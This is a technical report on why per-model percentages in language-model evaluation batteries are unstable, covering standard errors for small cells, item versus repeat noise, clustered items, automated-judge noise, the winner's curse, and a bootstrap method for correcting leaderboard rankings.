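# Unstable per-model results in language model evaluations: small samples, selection and what to report

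## Cells, trials and estimates in a multi-model battery

Evaluations of language models measure what a model can do or how often it behaves in a certain way, such as the share of exam questions it answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it carries out. Comparative evaluations run many models through many tests and report one percentage for each combination of model and test. Those percentages often rest on very few attempts, sometimes ten or fewer, and a percentage from ten attempts can change a great deal after forty more. This is easy to miss because a reported 60% could mean 6 successes out of 10 or 600 out of 1,000.

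A battery is a planned set of tests that evaluators give to several models under the same rules. The results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each test, or for each condition of a test (for instance, the same questions under different standing instructions). Each cell in the table holds one model's result on one test or condition and has its own estimate.

### How a budget thins out

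The cost of a battery grows with the number of models multiplied by the number of tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks with 1,000 questions each and five attempts per question, which requires one million calls per model. Each attempt is also expensive when the tests involve long jobs with tools. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of solving one task in some benchmarks at hundreds of US dollars. At $200 an attempt, 2,000 attempts cost $400,000.

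Evaluators usually start with a fixed budget of attempts and divide it among cells. Suppose the budget is 2,000 attempts. Using all of them on one model under one condition gives a well-measured cell, about the size of Pilditch's validation runs, which have 200 questions with ten attempts at each. With twenty models, each cell gets 100 attempts. Testing each of those models under ten conditions makes 200 cells, with 10 attempts each. The choice of how many models and conditions to test has then set the number of attempts per cell, without anyone deciding that 10 is enough.

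Cells this small are common enough that Luettgau and colleagues designed their statistical method with them in mind. They identify evaluations with fewer than 20 data points as the cases where the usual tools fail.

### Items, trials and repeats

An item is one question, task or scenario in a test. A trial is one attempt by one model at one item, which a grader scores once, here always as success or failure. This definition of a trial matches the one in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Further trials by the same model on the same item are repeats.

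Repeated trials are useful only because a model can answer the same item differently each time. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then drawing one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens, and at temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest. Even then, its answers can vary, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size varies with the load. The batch size can change the order in which the chip adds long series of numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one the model picks, and the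 rest of the answer then builds on that token.

*GYROval* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for cultural values, reports that the lab got 80 distinct completions from 1,000 runs at temperature zero, but only one when it used software whose arithmetic does not depend on batch size. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats for gpt-4o-mini and about 9% for llama3.1-8b, both small and by now old models. Differently worded outputs often get the same score, so scores change less often than the text does.

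Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results. He imagines a true/false test on which a model's chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across items. At normal temperature, the variance of a single score (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from differences between items and 1/6 from randomness in the answers. At temperature zero, every item becomes a certain success or a certain failure. The answers are no longer random, but the differences between items now contribute the full 1/4. Lowering the temperature therefore leaves the variance unchanged when there is one trial per item. When there are several, it increases the variance of the average score, because repeated trials average out randomness in the answers but not differences between items.

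Ten trials give a more precise estimate when they cover ten different items than when they repeat one item. In Miller's example, running a model once on each of ten items gives an estimate that typically misses the model's average over all such items by about 16 percentage points. Running it ten times on one item gives a typical miss of about 32 points, because the estimate then depends mostly on how easy that item is. Repetition may help even less on real tests. On the code benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), unlimited repeats could narrow the range of uncertainty by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model.

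Repeated runs are still useful, because an evaluator who runs every task only once cannot tell whether further runs would have agreed. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs of each, 4,400 runs in all, and a budget that covers only 1,100. Their design runs each task once and uses the remaining 220 runs to repeat randomly chosen tasks. It then uses the disagreements between first and second runs to judge how far the score can be off.

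These trials are meant to estimate the true rate, which is the share of successes that unlimited trials of the same kind would give. The estimate is the share observed so far. "Of the same kind" can mean two things, which *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes. An evaluator may want the model's accuracy on exactly the questions in the benchmark, in which case the items are fixed and only the answers vary. Or the evaluator may want its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, of which the benchmark is a sample. The estimate can be the same in both cases, but the uncertainty is larger in the second. NIST compared 22 models on three benchmarks and noted that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

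The choice matters more on some tests than on others. NIST mentions two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. One involves word problems about small tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models' results were more consistent across repeats of the same question but varied more between questions than on the logic task. An evaluator would therefore learn more about performance on the table problems by adding questions than by adding repeats. Unless stated otherwise, "true rate" below means the rate over the wider population, with a fresh item for each trial.

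### Standard error and confidence interval

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true rate that is due to sampling. For a success-or-failure score it follows from two short steps. Write p for the true rate and count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. One trial lands at distance 1 − p from the true rate with probability p, and at distance p with probability 1 − p, so its variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent trials divides the variance by n, and the square root brings the result back to the scale of the estimate:

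standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Since nobody knows p, evaluators put the estimate in its place. Miller recommends printing the standard error beside every reported score, and from it a reader can compute the usual 95% confidence interval: the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a rate of 30% the formula gives these values:

| Trials in the cell | Standard error | 95% interval around an estimate of 30% |
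|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 points | 2% to 58% |
| 50 | 6.5 points | 17% to 43% |
| 500 | 2.0 points | 26% to 34% |

Because n sits under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many trials. The budget of 2,000 trials would pin down one cell to within a standard error of about one point. Over 200 cells it leaves every one of them with 14.5. (At ten trials the interval in the table is itself only a rough one, and small samples call for better methods.)

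The formula is valid only for independent trials. Ten repeats of one item all share that item's chance of success, so an evaluator who treats each repeat as a new item can get the uncertainty badly wrong. On the benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, the estimated uncertainty was sometimes too large and sometimes too small, by roughly a factor of two. Correcting it would change which neighbours on the leaderboard count as distinguishable.

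A 95% confidence interval is a range of values for the true rate, and the 95% describes the method that produces it. If evaluators repeated the same study many times with fresh trials, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true rate. Any one interval either contains it or does not, and evaluators cannot tell which from the data. Cheng and colleagues set a strict requirement for their intervals, which must have at least 95% coverage over random selections of runs for every possible set of outcomes.

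In a battery of 200 cells, about ten of the 95% confidence intervals will miss the true rate, even if the intervals work as intended. The 95% rate doesn't apply to a cell that somebody picked for its striking value, because that choice introduces selection bias. The intervals also account only for sampling error. If the grader marks correct answers as wrong, more trials will narrow the interval around the wrong number.

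### Three questions for one cell

People use a cell's result, such as 3 successes in 10 trials, to answer at least three questions, and ten trials are better evidence for some of them than for others.

A single cell gives only a rough estimate of how often a model shows a behavior. If the model shows it in three of ten trials, the estimate is 30%, with a wide margin of error. That may be enough to rule out a rate of 90%, but it can't support a decision that depends on a threshold near 30%. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a safety rule that treats 25% correct on some test as the point of concern, and ask whether 24.9% is harmless and 25.1% risky. Ten trials can't separate those two rates, because the closest possible estimates are 20% and 30%.

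When two models' rates are compared, both estimates are uncertain and their variances add. If two cells each have a true rate of 30% and ten trials, the standard error of their difference is about 20 points, so a gap has to reach roughly 40 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. With fifty trials each, the required gap is still about 18 points. Evaluators can reduce this uncertainty by giving both models the same items and comparing scores item by item, because part of the luck in the choice of items cancels out. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference when the two models' item scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. This helps, but ten trials per cell are still too few for a reliable comparison. Even with 164 items, an invented example of Miller's has two models 3.1 points apart with an interval for the difference that runs from −7.2 to +1.0.

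A single cell matters little when estimating how often models in general show a behavior, because the other models' cells count too. Twenty cells of ten independent trials each give 200 trials, and if all the models share a rate of 30%, the standard error of the average is about 3 points. If the rates differ between models, the number of models matters as well as the number of trials. For example, if the true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, treating the twenty as a sample of models at large adds a further uncertainty of about 2 points, which more trials on the same twenty models won't reduce. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since batteries tend to include several models from one developer, and closely related models are likely to perform alike.

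Researchers can learn something fairly useful about models in general from a battery with ten trials per cell, but almost nothing about which of two models performs better. Readers may still be tempted to use the results table to make that comparison.

### The running example

This report uses one example throughout. Twenty models take one test, and the true rate in each of the twenty cells is 30%. Each model first runs ten independent trials, for a total of 200. Each later runs forty more, which brings every cell to fifty trials and the battery to 1,000. The estimates at ten trials are interim, meaning that more trials are planned, and those at fifty are final.

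This is an idealisation. Real models differ from one another, they usually face the same items, and their trials sometimes crash or run out of time. The example uses equal rates so that any gaps between the twenty estimates cannot come from differences between the models. Someone looking at a real battery sees the gaps without knowing whether such differences produced them.

Such estimates move between the early trials and the last for four reasons. The most basic is sampling noise, which affects every cell, including those nobody looks at. The second is selection. People pick out the cells with extreme values, which are the cells with the most noise. The third is early looks, in which evaluators check the results before the battery is complete and use them to decide whether to continue. The fourth is that some trials are missing for systematic reasons, so the finished trials are not a fair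 sample of those planned.

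## How far an estimate moves as trials are added

Suppose evaluators have run n of a cell's N planned trials and have not singled out the cell for its result. They can calculate how much the estimate is likely to change before running the remaining trials.

The final estimate contains the interim one. With m = N − n trials still to come, it is a weighted average in which the interim estimate has weight n/N and the average of the new trials has weight m/N. Subtracting the interim estimate gives:

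final − interim = (m/N) × (average of the new trials − interim estimate)

The two terms in brackets come from different trials, so they are independent and their variances add: p(1 − p)/m for the new trials and p(1 − p)/n for the old ones. Multiplying the sum by (m/N)² and simplifying gives:

variance of the change = p(1 − p) × (1/n − 1/N)

The square root of the right-hand side is the typical change. The right-hand side also equals the variance of the interim estimate minus the variance of the final one. An analyst who treated the two estimates as independent would add those variances and overestimate the typical change.

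In the running example the true rate is 30%, so p(1 − p) is 0.21. When the number of trials increases from 10 to 50, the variance of the change is 0.21 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 0.0168, and the typical change, its square root, is about 13 percentage points. When it increases from 40 to 50, the variance is 0.21 × (0.025 − 0.02) = 0.00105, and the typical change is about 3 points.

| Trials so far | Typical change by trial 50 | Typical distance from the true rate now |
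|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0 points | 14.5 points |
| 20 | 7.9 points | 10.2 points |
| 30 | 5.3 points | 8.4 points |
| 40 | 3.2 points | 7.2 points |
| 50 | none | 6.5 points |

The estimate stops moving much before it becomes accurate. After 40 of the 50 trials, the last ten can't move it far because they make up only a fifth of the final data, but it is still typically 7 points from the true rate. If an evaluator stops when the running percentage looks steady, that steadiness mostly reflects the small weight of each new trial.

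Across the twenty models, about six cells will change by at least 14 points between trial 10 and trial 50, about three by at least 20, and about one by at least 26.

### Up or down

The interim and final estimates both equal the true rate on average, so the average change between them is zero. Across many unselected cells, the rises and falls cancel.

As trials are added, the rises and falls in cells' estimates cancel in total size on average, though the number of cells that rise can differ from the number that fall. Suppose a behaviour has a true rate of 5%. After ten trials, about 60% of cells show no instances, so their estimates are 5 points too low. The other 40% show at least one instance, and their estimates are about 7.5 points too high on average. For rare behaviours, an evaluator should therefore expect many cells with no instances to show a first one in later trials.

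None of this applies to a cell that someone noticed because its estimate was high. That estimate will fall on average as trials are added, and by more than the typical change given here.

Nobody knows p in advance, but the formula still gives an upper limit on the typical change, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%. The typical change from 10 to 50 trials is 14 points when p is 50% and 8.5 points when p is 10%. Evaluators can print such a figure beside the interim table before running more trials.

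The formula also assumes that later trials are of the same kind as earlier ones. Switching to other machines halfway through might break that assumption. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reports that scores for the same models on a 30-item mathematics test differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Some of that gap may be ordinary noise, since the test is small.

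### Items and repeats

So far every trial has used a fresh item. When trials repeat items, the noise has two parts that shrink at different speeds.

If q is a model's chance of success on one item, write B for the variance of q across items, and W for the average of q(1 − q), the variance between repeats of the same item. With I items and R repeats of each, the estimate has

variance = B/I + W/(I × R)

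For success-or-failure scores, B and W add up to p(1 − p), so with one trial per item this is the same formula as before. Repeating trials on the same items reduces only the second term, so reducing the first requires more items.

Suppose that in the running example B is 0.14 and W is 0.07. This split is invented, but it is not far from what was seen on one code benchmark. Each model has done ten trials on ten items, and the evaluator can run forty more.

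| Plan | Standard error at the end | Typical change from the first ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items, once each | 6.5 points | 13.0 points |
| 10 items, five times each | 12.4 points | 7.5 points |
| 10 items, without limit | 11.8 points | 8.4 points |

Using the forty trials for repeats makes the estimate look steadier, with a typical change of 7.5 points instead of the 13 that new items would give, but leaves it almost twice as far from the true rate. The interim and final estimates share the same ten items, so if those items happen to be easy, both estimates are too high by the same amount and comparing them won't show the error. A small change is good evidence of accuracy only if the new trials used new items.

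Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise, and gives an example with no prediction noise. Two models answer the same 100 true/false questions, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. One gets 50 right and the other 52. Re-running the test would always give the same scores, but another 100 questions from the same source could easily reverse the order, because the number a model gets right has a standard deviation of about 5.

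How much repeats help depends on the sizes of B and W. In Miller's imagined true/false test, W is twice B. Compared with one answer per item, two answers cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

Repeated runs helped less on real code problems. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* covers 16 models, each run five times on 99 recent programming problems. On about 80% of the problems, a model passed all five runs or failed all five, leaving little variation between repeats to average out. The median correlation between runs on the same problem was 0.74. With that value, the paper's formula for the loss of information gives a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.74, or about 4, so the 495 runs per model were worth about as much as 125 single runs on separate problems for predicting results on new problems.

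Other tests have much less stable items. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) gives 200 multiple-choice questions to agents that use a scientific simulator. In four runs of GPT-5.1 under one set-up, 59% of the questions got a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the overall score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between runs. With so few runs, that figure is a rough estimate, and it is probably somewhat too high. If the answers were independent, the long-run standard deviation would be at most 3.5 points, the same as for 200 coin tosses.

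*ReasonBENCH* (2025) compared several systems on several benchmarks and found that differences between whole reruns explained only about 1% of the variance in item-level results. Item difficulty and how well particular systems suited particular tasks explained far more. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, presumably including the randomness of individual answers. A run's overall score can therefore be quite steady while many of its individual answers change.

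An evaluator can measure the split with a pilot, for which *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* recommends two or three runs per item. If new items are free, running each item once gives the most precise estimate. On this code benchmark, repeated runs became worthwhile once a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as a model run, and five runs per problem would be the best choice only if a problem cost about 70 to 90 times as much as a run.

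There is more reason to run repeats when comparing two models on the same items. Wang found that in these comparisons, the noise between repeats was usually the larger of the two parts of the total noise.

### What repeated runs have measured

The largest of these measurements is in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026). They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported fault in real software and automated tests check the result. They tested three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) in two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and pass results back to it. They ran each of the six pairs at two temperature settings, one of them zero, and completed ten full runs of each of the twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

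Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points. The range depends on the number of runs, since ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations and twenty would span more. The standard deviation is more useful to someone who has seen only one run. If it is 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged system will typically differ by about 2 points.

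Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread for any of the six pairs. A single different token can change whether an agent succeeds. In two runs at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B worked on the same fault in the web framework Django, and the first 93 tokens matched. The runs differed at the next token, after which one searched a single file and the other searched a whole directory. The first run put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second found the right place and passed.

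All ten runs in each configuration used the same 500 tasks, so the spread between runs does not include noise from the choice of tasks. The formula gives a rough estimate of that noise. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For 500 independent tasks at that rate, the full standard error of a single run is 2.1 points, so the choice of tasks must also contribute about 1.5 points. Averaging the ten runs reduces the run-to-run part to about 0.5 points, but the uncertainty about performance on other tasks of this kind is still about 1.6 points.

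Smaller tests have more of both kinds of noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, using 20 random seeds for each model. A seed is the number that starts a computer's random draws, so changing it gives a new set of answers. Each problem is worth 3.3 points.

The paper's text gives standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds on its tests. A standard deviation of 15 points isn't possible on AIME'24 if the answers are independent. The largest possible value is 9.1 points, which occurs when a model has a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems. In the paper's table of results over ten seeds, no model's standard deviation on this test exceeds 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 7. The 15 points are more likely the gap between a model's best and worst seeds.

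One of their models, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds. At that accuracy, the full standard error on 30 independent problems is 8.3 points, so the choice of problems accounts for about 6.7. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the 4.8 points to about 1.5, which gives a better estimate of how the model does on these 30 problems but doesn't reduce the 6.7 points due to the choice of problems. The same model averaged 22.3% on the following year's competition, which had 30 different problems. Chance differences between the two sets of problems could produce a gap of about this size (6.4 points), although the later set may simply be harder.

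Repeated runs don't always disagree this much. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of how well models operate particle physics software, reports five runs for each of ten models, all scored by a fixed program. On the 28 main tasks, the standard deviation between runs averaged only 1.3 points, and the largest was 2.8. The models probably produced much the same work each time. But 28 tasks are a small sample, and close agreement between runs is no reason to expect similar scores on 28 other tasks.

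The Arabic-centred models in *Jais 3* (2026) had similarly steady results over three runs per benchmark, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than a point. The exceptions were mostly small tests, including one with 100 questions where the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. A cell with ten trials is a tenth of that size, so a steady score on a large benchmark is a poor guide to how steady a battery's cells will be.

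### Related items count for less

Results on different items can be correlated, much as repeats of one item are. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong. Statisticians call such a group of questions a cluster.

If each cluster has k items, and scores within a cluster have correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is larger than for unrelated items by a factor of

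1 + (k − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of items by this factor gives the number of unrelated items that would be equally informative. That number falls from the full number of items when the correlation is 0 to the number of clusters when it is 1. Suppose the fifty trials in the running example were five questions on each of ten passages, with a correlation of 0.5. The factor is then 3, so the fifty trials are as informative as about 17 unrelated ones, and the standard error is 11 points rather than the 6.5 given by the simple formula.

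Miller computed the correction for real Anthropic models on three tests. On RACE-H, a set of school reading questions, it raised the standard error by only 10%. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems translated into several languages, it multiplied the standard error by 1.88. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it multiplied the standard error by 3.05. Dividing 9,622 by the square of 3.05 gives about 1,000, which is the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision.

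When questions are clustered, the order of the trials also affects interim results. If an evaluator works through the ten passages one after another, the first ten trials cover only two of them. The interim estimate then has a standard error of 25 points, and the typical change by trial 50 is 22 points. If the first ten trials take one question from each passage, the standard error is back to 14.5 points. Shuffling the questions before starting gives most of this benefit.

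Sets of agent tasks probably have the same problem. Many SWE-bench tasks come from the same few software projects, and a model that works well on Django code has an advantage on all the Django tasks. The estimate of 1.6 points for DeepSWE-preview is likely too small because it was calculated as if the 500 tasks were unrelated.

### The noise of an automated judge

Many tests have no answer key that a program could check. Evaluators then often have a second language model, known as a judge, grade the replies, and a judge can give different verdicts on the same reply. Write J for the average variance between verdicts on one reply, and suppose the judge grades every reply K times. The variance of the estimate gains a third term:

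variance = B/I + W/(I × R) + J/(I × R × K)

Grading the same replies again reduces only the last term. If each trial uses a fresh item and gets one verdict, p(1 − p)/n already includes J, with p now the rate at which the judge would pass the model's replies. Each recorded success or failure reflects random variation in both the judge and the model, so adding J separately would count the judge's variation twice. This holds only if the judge's errors on different replies are unrelated. If the judge is stricter on every reply during one pass (one complete grading of the replies), more replies will not average out the resulting error.

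In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, a report on a Tamil language model, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) had a model judge grade the same 100 replies four times. The judge, Kimi K3 at temperature zero, marked each reply as usable or not. It marked 57 replies as usable on the first pass, then 46, 49 and 52. The first pass had given their model a lead of 57 to 45 over an earlier version, which the later passes did not reproduce.

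Between the first two passes, 13 verdicts changed, all on borderline replies. The total fell by 11, so 12 verdicts must have changed from usable to unusable and one the other way. If each change were equally likely in either direction, 13 changes would typically shift the total by less than 4, and a split this lopsided would occur about once in 300 tries. The judge may have been more lenient throughout the first pass, or the difference may be due to chance; four passes are too few to tell.

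The standard deviation of the four totals is 4.7 points, nearly as large as the 5-point standard error for 100 fresh prompts at a rate near 50%. The judge alone produced this variation. Because the prompts and replies were held fixed, the four passes don't measure how the score would change if the model answered again or if someone wrote 100 other prompts. Kumaresan and colleagues now report the average over several passes and treat differences of a few points on sets of this size as unresolved.

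A judge's verdicts can change between runs even at temperature zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that verdicts flipped 2.8% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini at that setting, down from more than 13% for both at temperature 1. For GPT-4.1-mini, the flips were concentrated on 7 of 29 questions. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports flip rates of 2% to 9% for frontier models repeating a verdict under unchanged conditions. The temperature-zero results contradict evaluations that assume no such noise, such as *Jais 3*, which states that its judges add no sampling variation because they always choose the likeliest token.

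At those rates the judge usually adds less noise than the choice of items. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) looked at leaderboards in which a judge compares models' answers. Between a fifth and three quarters of the pairs of neighbouring models were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because the number of prompts was limited. The main judge's randomness added at most one more such pair. Judge noise was probably towards the high end in the Agaram passes, which used a set with many borderline replies.

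Changing the judge made a bigger difference than re-running it. *Pinned and Still Unstable* lists 15 pairs of models that the researchers expected to rank in a particular order. Twelve of those orderings held in every re-run of the main judge, but only eight held with every judge. A judge that consistently favors one style of answer will do so in every run, so evaluators need a second judge or human graders to detect the preference.

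## Why the cells that stand out are overstated

Readers of an interim table look for the best model, the worst model and any surprising result. Luck in the early trials partly determines which cells stand out in these ways, so the results in those cells tend to be overstated. Statisticians call this error selection bias, or the winner's curse when it affects the top result.

### The highest of twenty equal cells

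Each estimate in the running example is unbiased, meaning it equals the true rate on average. In a single battery, some of the twenty models get more than three successes by luck and others fewer, and sorting the table moves the lucky ones to the top.

The binomial distribution gives the chance of each number of successes in ten trials. A model with a true rate of 30% gets 5 or fewer with probability 0.953. The chance that all twenty models do so is 0.953 to the power of 20, or 0.38, so in 62% of batteries at least one model gets 6 or more. Repeating this for every count gives the average for the highest cell. Write F(k) for the probability that one cell has at most k successes, with J cells of n trials each:

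average highest count = Σ (1 − F(k)^J), summed over k from 0 to n − 1

With twenty cells and ten trials per cell, the sum is 5.8 successes. The top estimate in the table is therefore 58% on average, 28 points above the true rate.

A model with a true rate of 30% has about a 1 in 94 chance of scoring 7 or more out of 10. If an evaluator tests twenty such models, there is a 19% chance that at least one scores that high. An evaluator who notices a 7 in the table and calculates its probability as if that were the only model tested will therefore underestimate the chance of seeing such a score by a factor of about 18.

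Each model then runs its forty further trials. Luck in the first ten has no effect on these, so the leading model averages 12 successes in forty, like any other. Its expected total is 17.8 out of 50, or 36%. This is about 22 points lower than its expected rate after ten trials, while an unpicked cell typically changes by 13 points in either direction. The fall is also close to certain, because a model at 6 out of 10 would need at least 24 successes in its next forty trials to keep its 60%, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10,000.

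The lowest results in the table tend to be too low. The lowest cell averages 0.6 successes in ten trials, or 6%, and in 44% of batteries at least one model has none. If that cell is extended to fifty trials, its expected estimate rises to about 25%. If the trials count harmful behaviour, the model that looks safest does so mostly by luck, and a developer who advertises its 6% understates the true rate by a factor of five.

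### More cells and more trials

The same sum gives the average highest estimate for other batteries in which every true rate is 30%:

| Cells compared | 10 trials each | 50 trials each | 500 trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| 5 | 47% | 38% | 32% |
| 20 | 58% | 42% | 34% |
| 200 | 72% | 48% | 36% |

The excess over 30% is roughly the standard error times a factor that depends on the number of cells: 0.56 for two cells, 1.16 for five, 1.87 for twenty and 2.75 for 200. The factor grows quickly at first and then slowly. More trials per cell shrink the excess at the same rate as the standard error. Spreading a budget of 2,000 trials over 200 cells therefore produces a large excess, because there are many cells to pick from and few trials in each.

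The table gives 42% for twenty cells with fifty trials each, although the early leader was expected to end at 36%. The 42% is higher because it is the rate for whichever model leads after fifty trials, usually a different model that also got lucky. Waiting for the final table still leaves a winner's curse of 12 points, down from 28.

The winner's curse is milder in real batteries than in the example, partly because models usually answer the same items. An easy set of items raises all their scores, so it doesn't help any one model reach the top. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, which reduces it from 28 points to about 20.

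Models also differ in true ability, and a large enough gap decides the winner regardless of luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, simulated two models on 500 tasks. With true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43% of the time, and the winner's score was 1.2 points too high on average. With true rates of 50% and 60%, the excess was less than 0.01 points. The winner's score is most overstated when many models are close together, which is also when readers most want to know which is best.

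### Regression to the mean and fresh trials

The leader's fall from 58% to 36% is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of results picked for being extreme to become less extreme as more data arrive. This can happen without any change to the model. If an evaluator fixes a bug in the grader after the tenth trial and then checks the top cell, its score will probably drop even if the fix had no effect.

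The 36% is itself about 6 points too high, because a fifth of its data comes from the ten lucky trials that led the evaluator to pick the cell. The forty new trials alone average 30%. They give an unbiased estimate for the leader, with a standard error of 7.2 points, as long as the evaluator chose the cell before seeing them and reports them whatever the result. An evaluator confirming a striking cell should therefore report the new trials on their own line, next to the pooled figure. Confirming one cell this way takes 40 trials, while extending the whole battery takes 800.

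When the true rates differ, the leader loses only part of its lead. Suppose the true rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points and follow a beta distribution, a common choice for quantities between 0 and 1. A model that gets 6 out of 10 then has an expected true rate of 40%, so two thirds of its 30-point lead over the average was luck. Partial pooling applies this kind of correction to every cell.

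Selecting results by statistical significance exaggerates them in the same way. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) explains that when a medical treatment has a small effect and the trial is small, most estimates aren't significant, and those that are significant are mostly ones that chance made too large. It cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with only a 6% chance of detecting the true effect. The significant results were 9.7 times too large on average, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

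The same arithmetic applies to a battery with ten trials per cell, where the gap between two models has to reach about 40 points to be significant. If the true difference is 10 points, every significant gap in the right direction is at least four times the true one. Tanboga adds that researchers then use the inflated effect to plan the follow-up study and make it too small. An evaluator who believed the models scored 30% and 70% would plan about 20 trials per model, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the true scores were 30% and 40%, the same chance would take about 350 trials per model.

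### Correcting a leaderboard for luck

Xu and colleagues extend the winner's curse to every position in a ranking. They define the rank-induced bias at rank k as the average difference between the score at that rank and the true rate of the model that holds it, so the bias at rank 1 is the winner's curse. Among models of equal ability, the bias is positive near the top and negative near the bottom.

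Anyone who could repeat a benchmark many times with fresh tasks, and who knew the true rates, could measure this bias directly. A bootstrap imitates the repetition using only the tasks already run. It draws tasks at random from the benchmark, with replacement, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all. It then uses the models' scores on the full benchmark in place of their true rates. Xu and colleagues' version has these steps:

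1. From N tasks, draw a smaller number m, keeping every model's result on each drawn task together.
2. Rank the models by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. For each rank, take the model that landed there and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times, average the differences for each rank, and multiply by √(m/N).

Drawing whole tasks preserves the correlation between models that comes from sharing items. Drawing fewer than N tasks helps because some of the gaps on the observed leaderboard are due to luck. Suppose two equally good models happen to be a point apart. In a full-size resample, the accidental leader keeps some of its advantage, so it wins more often than it should and needs less luck to win. The measured excess is then too small. A smaller resample adds noise that outweighs accidental gaps but not large real ones.

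That extra noise also makes the measured excess too large for the full benchmark, so the last step rescales it. By default, m is N to the power 0.9, rounded down. For 500 tasks, m is 268 and the scaling factor is √(268/500), or about 0.73.

Xu and colleagues also count how often each model lands at each rank across the resamples. From these counts they compute an 80% rank interval for each model, dropping the highest and lowest tenth of its ranks. To form tiers, they start at the top of the leaderboard and add models as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The first model whose interval breaks that overlap starts a new tier. They call the whole package RULER, for Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report.

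The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 173 entries, each a model with its scaffold. Two entries shared the lead at 79.2%, and the third scored 78.8%. RULER lowers the leaders to 78.3% and the third entry to 78.2%, which shrinks the gap from 0.4 points to 0.1. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third entry in 26.4%. Each leader's rank interval runs from 1 to 6, and 13 entries belong to the leading tier. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because of flawed items, a separate problem that correcting for luck cannot fix.

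The audit covered 14 benchmarks from five families. The adjustment at rank 1 ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven benchmarks. On twelve of them the leading tier held more than one entry. Five examples cover the range:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Adjustment | Entries in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.81% | 0.09 points | 2 |
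| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.25% | 0.18 points | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20% | 0.90 points | 13 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.00% | 3.07 points | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78% | 3.86 points | 19 |

The two largest adjustments are for the two benchmarks with only 50 tasks, which is consistent with the arithmetic for equal cells. WildBench has the most tasks, and its graded scores vary less from task to task than pass/fail scores would.

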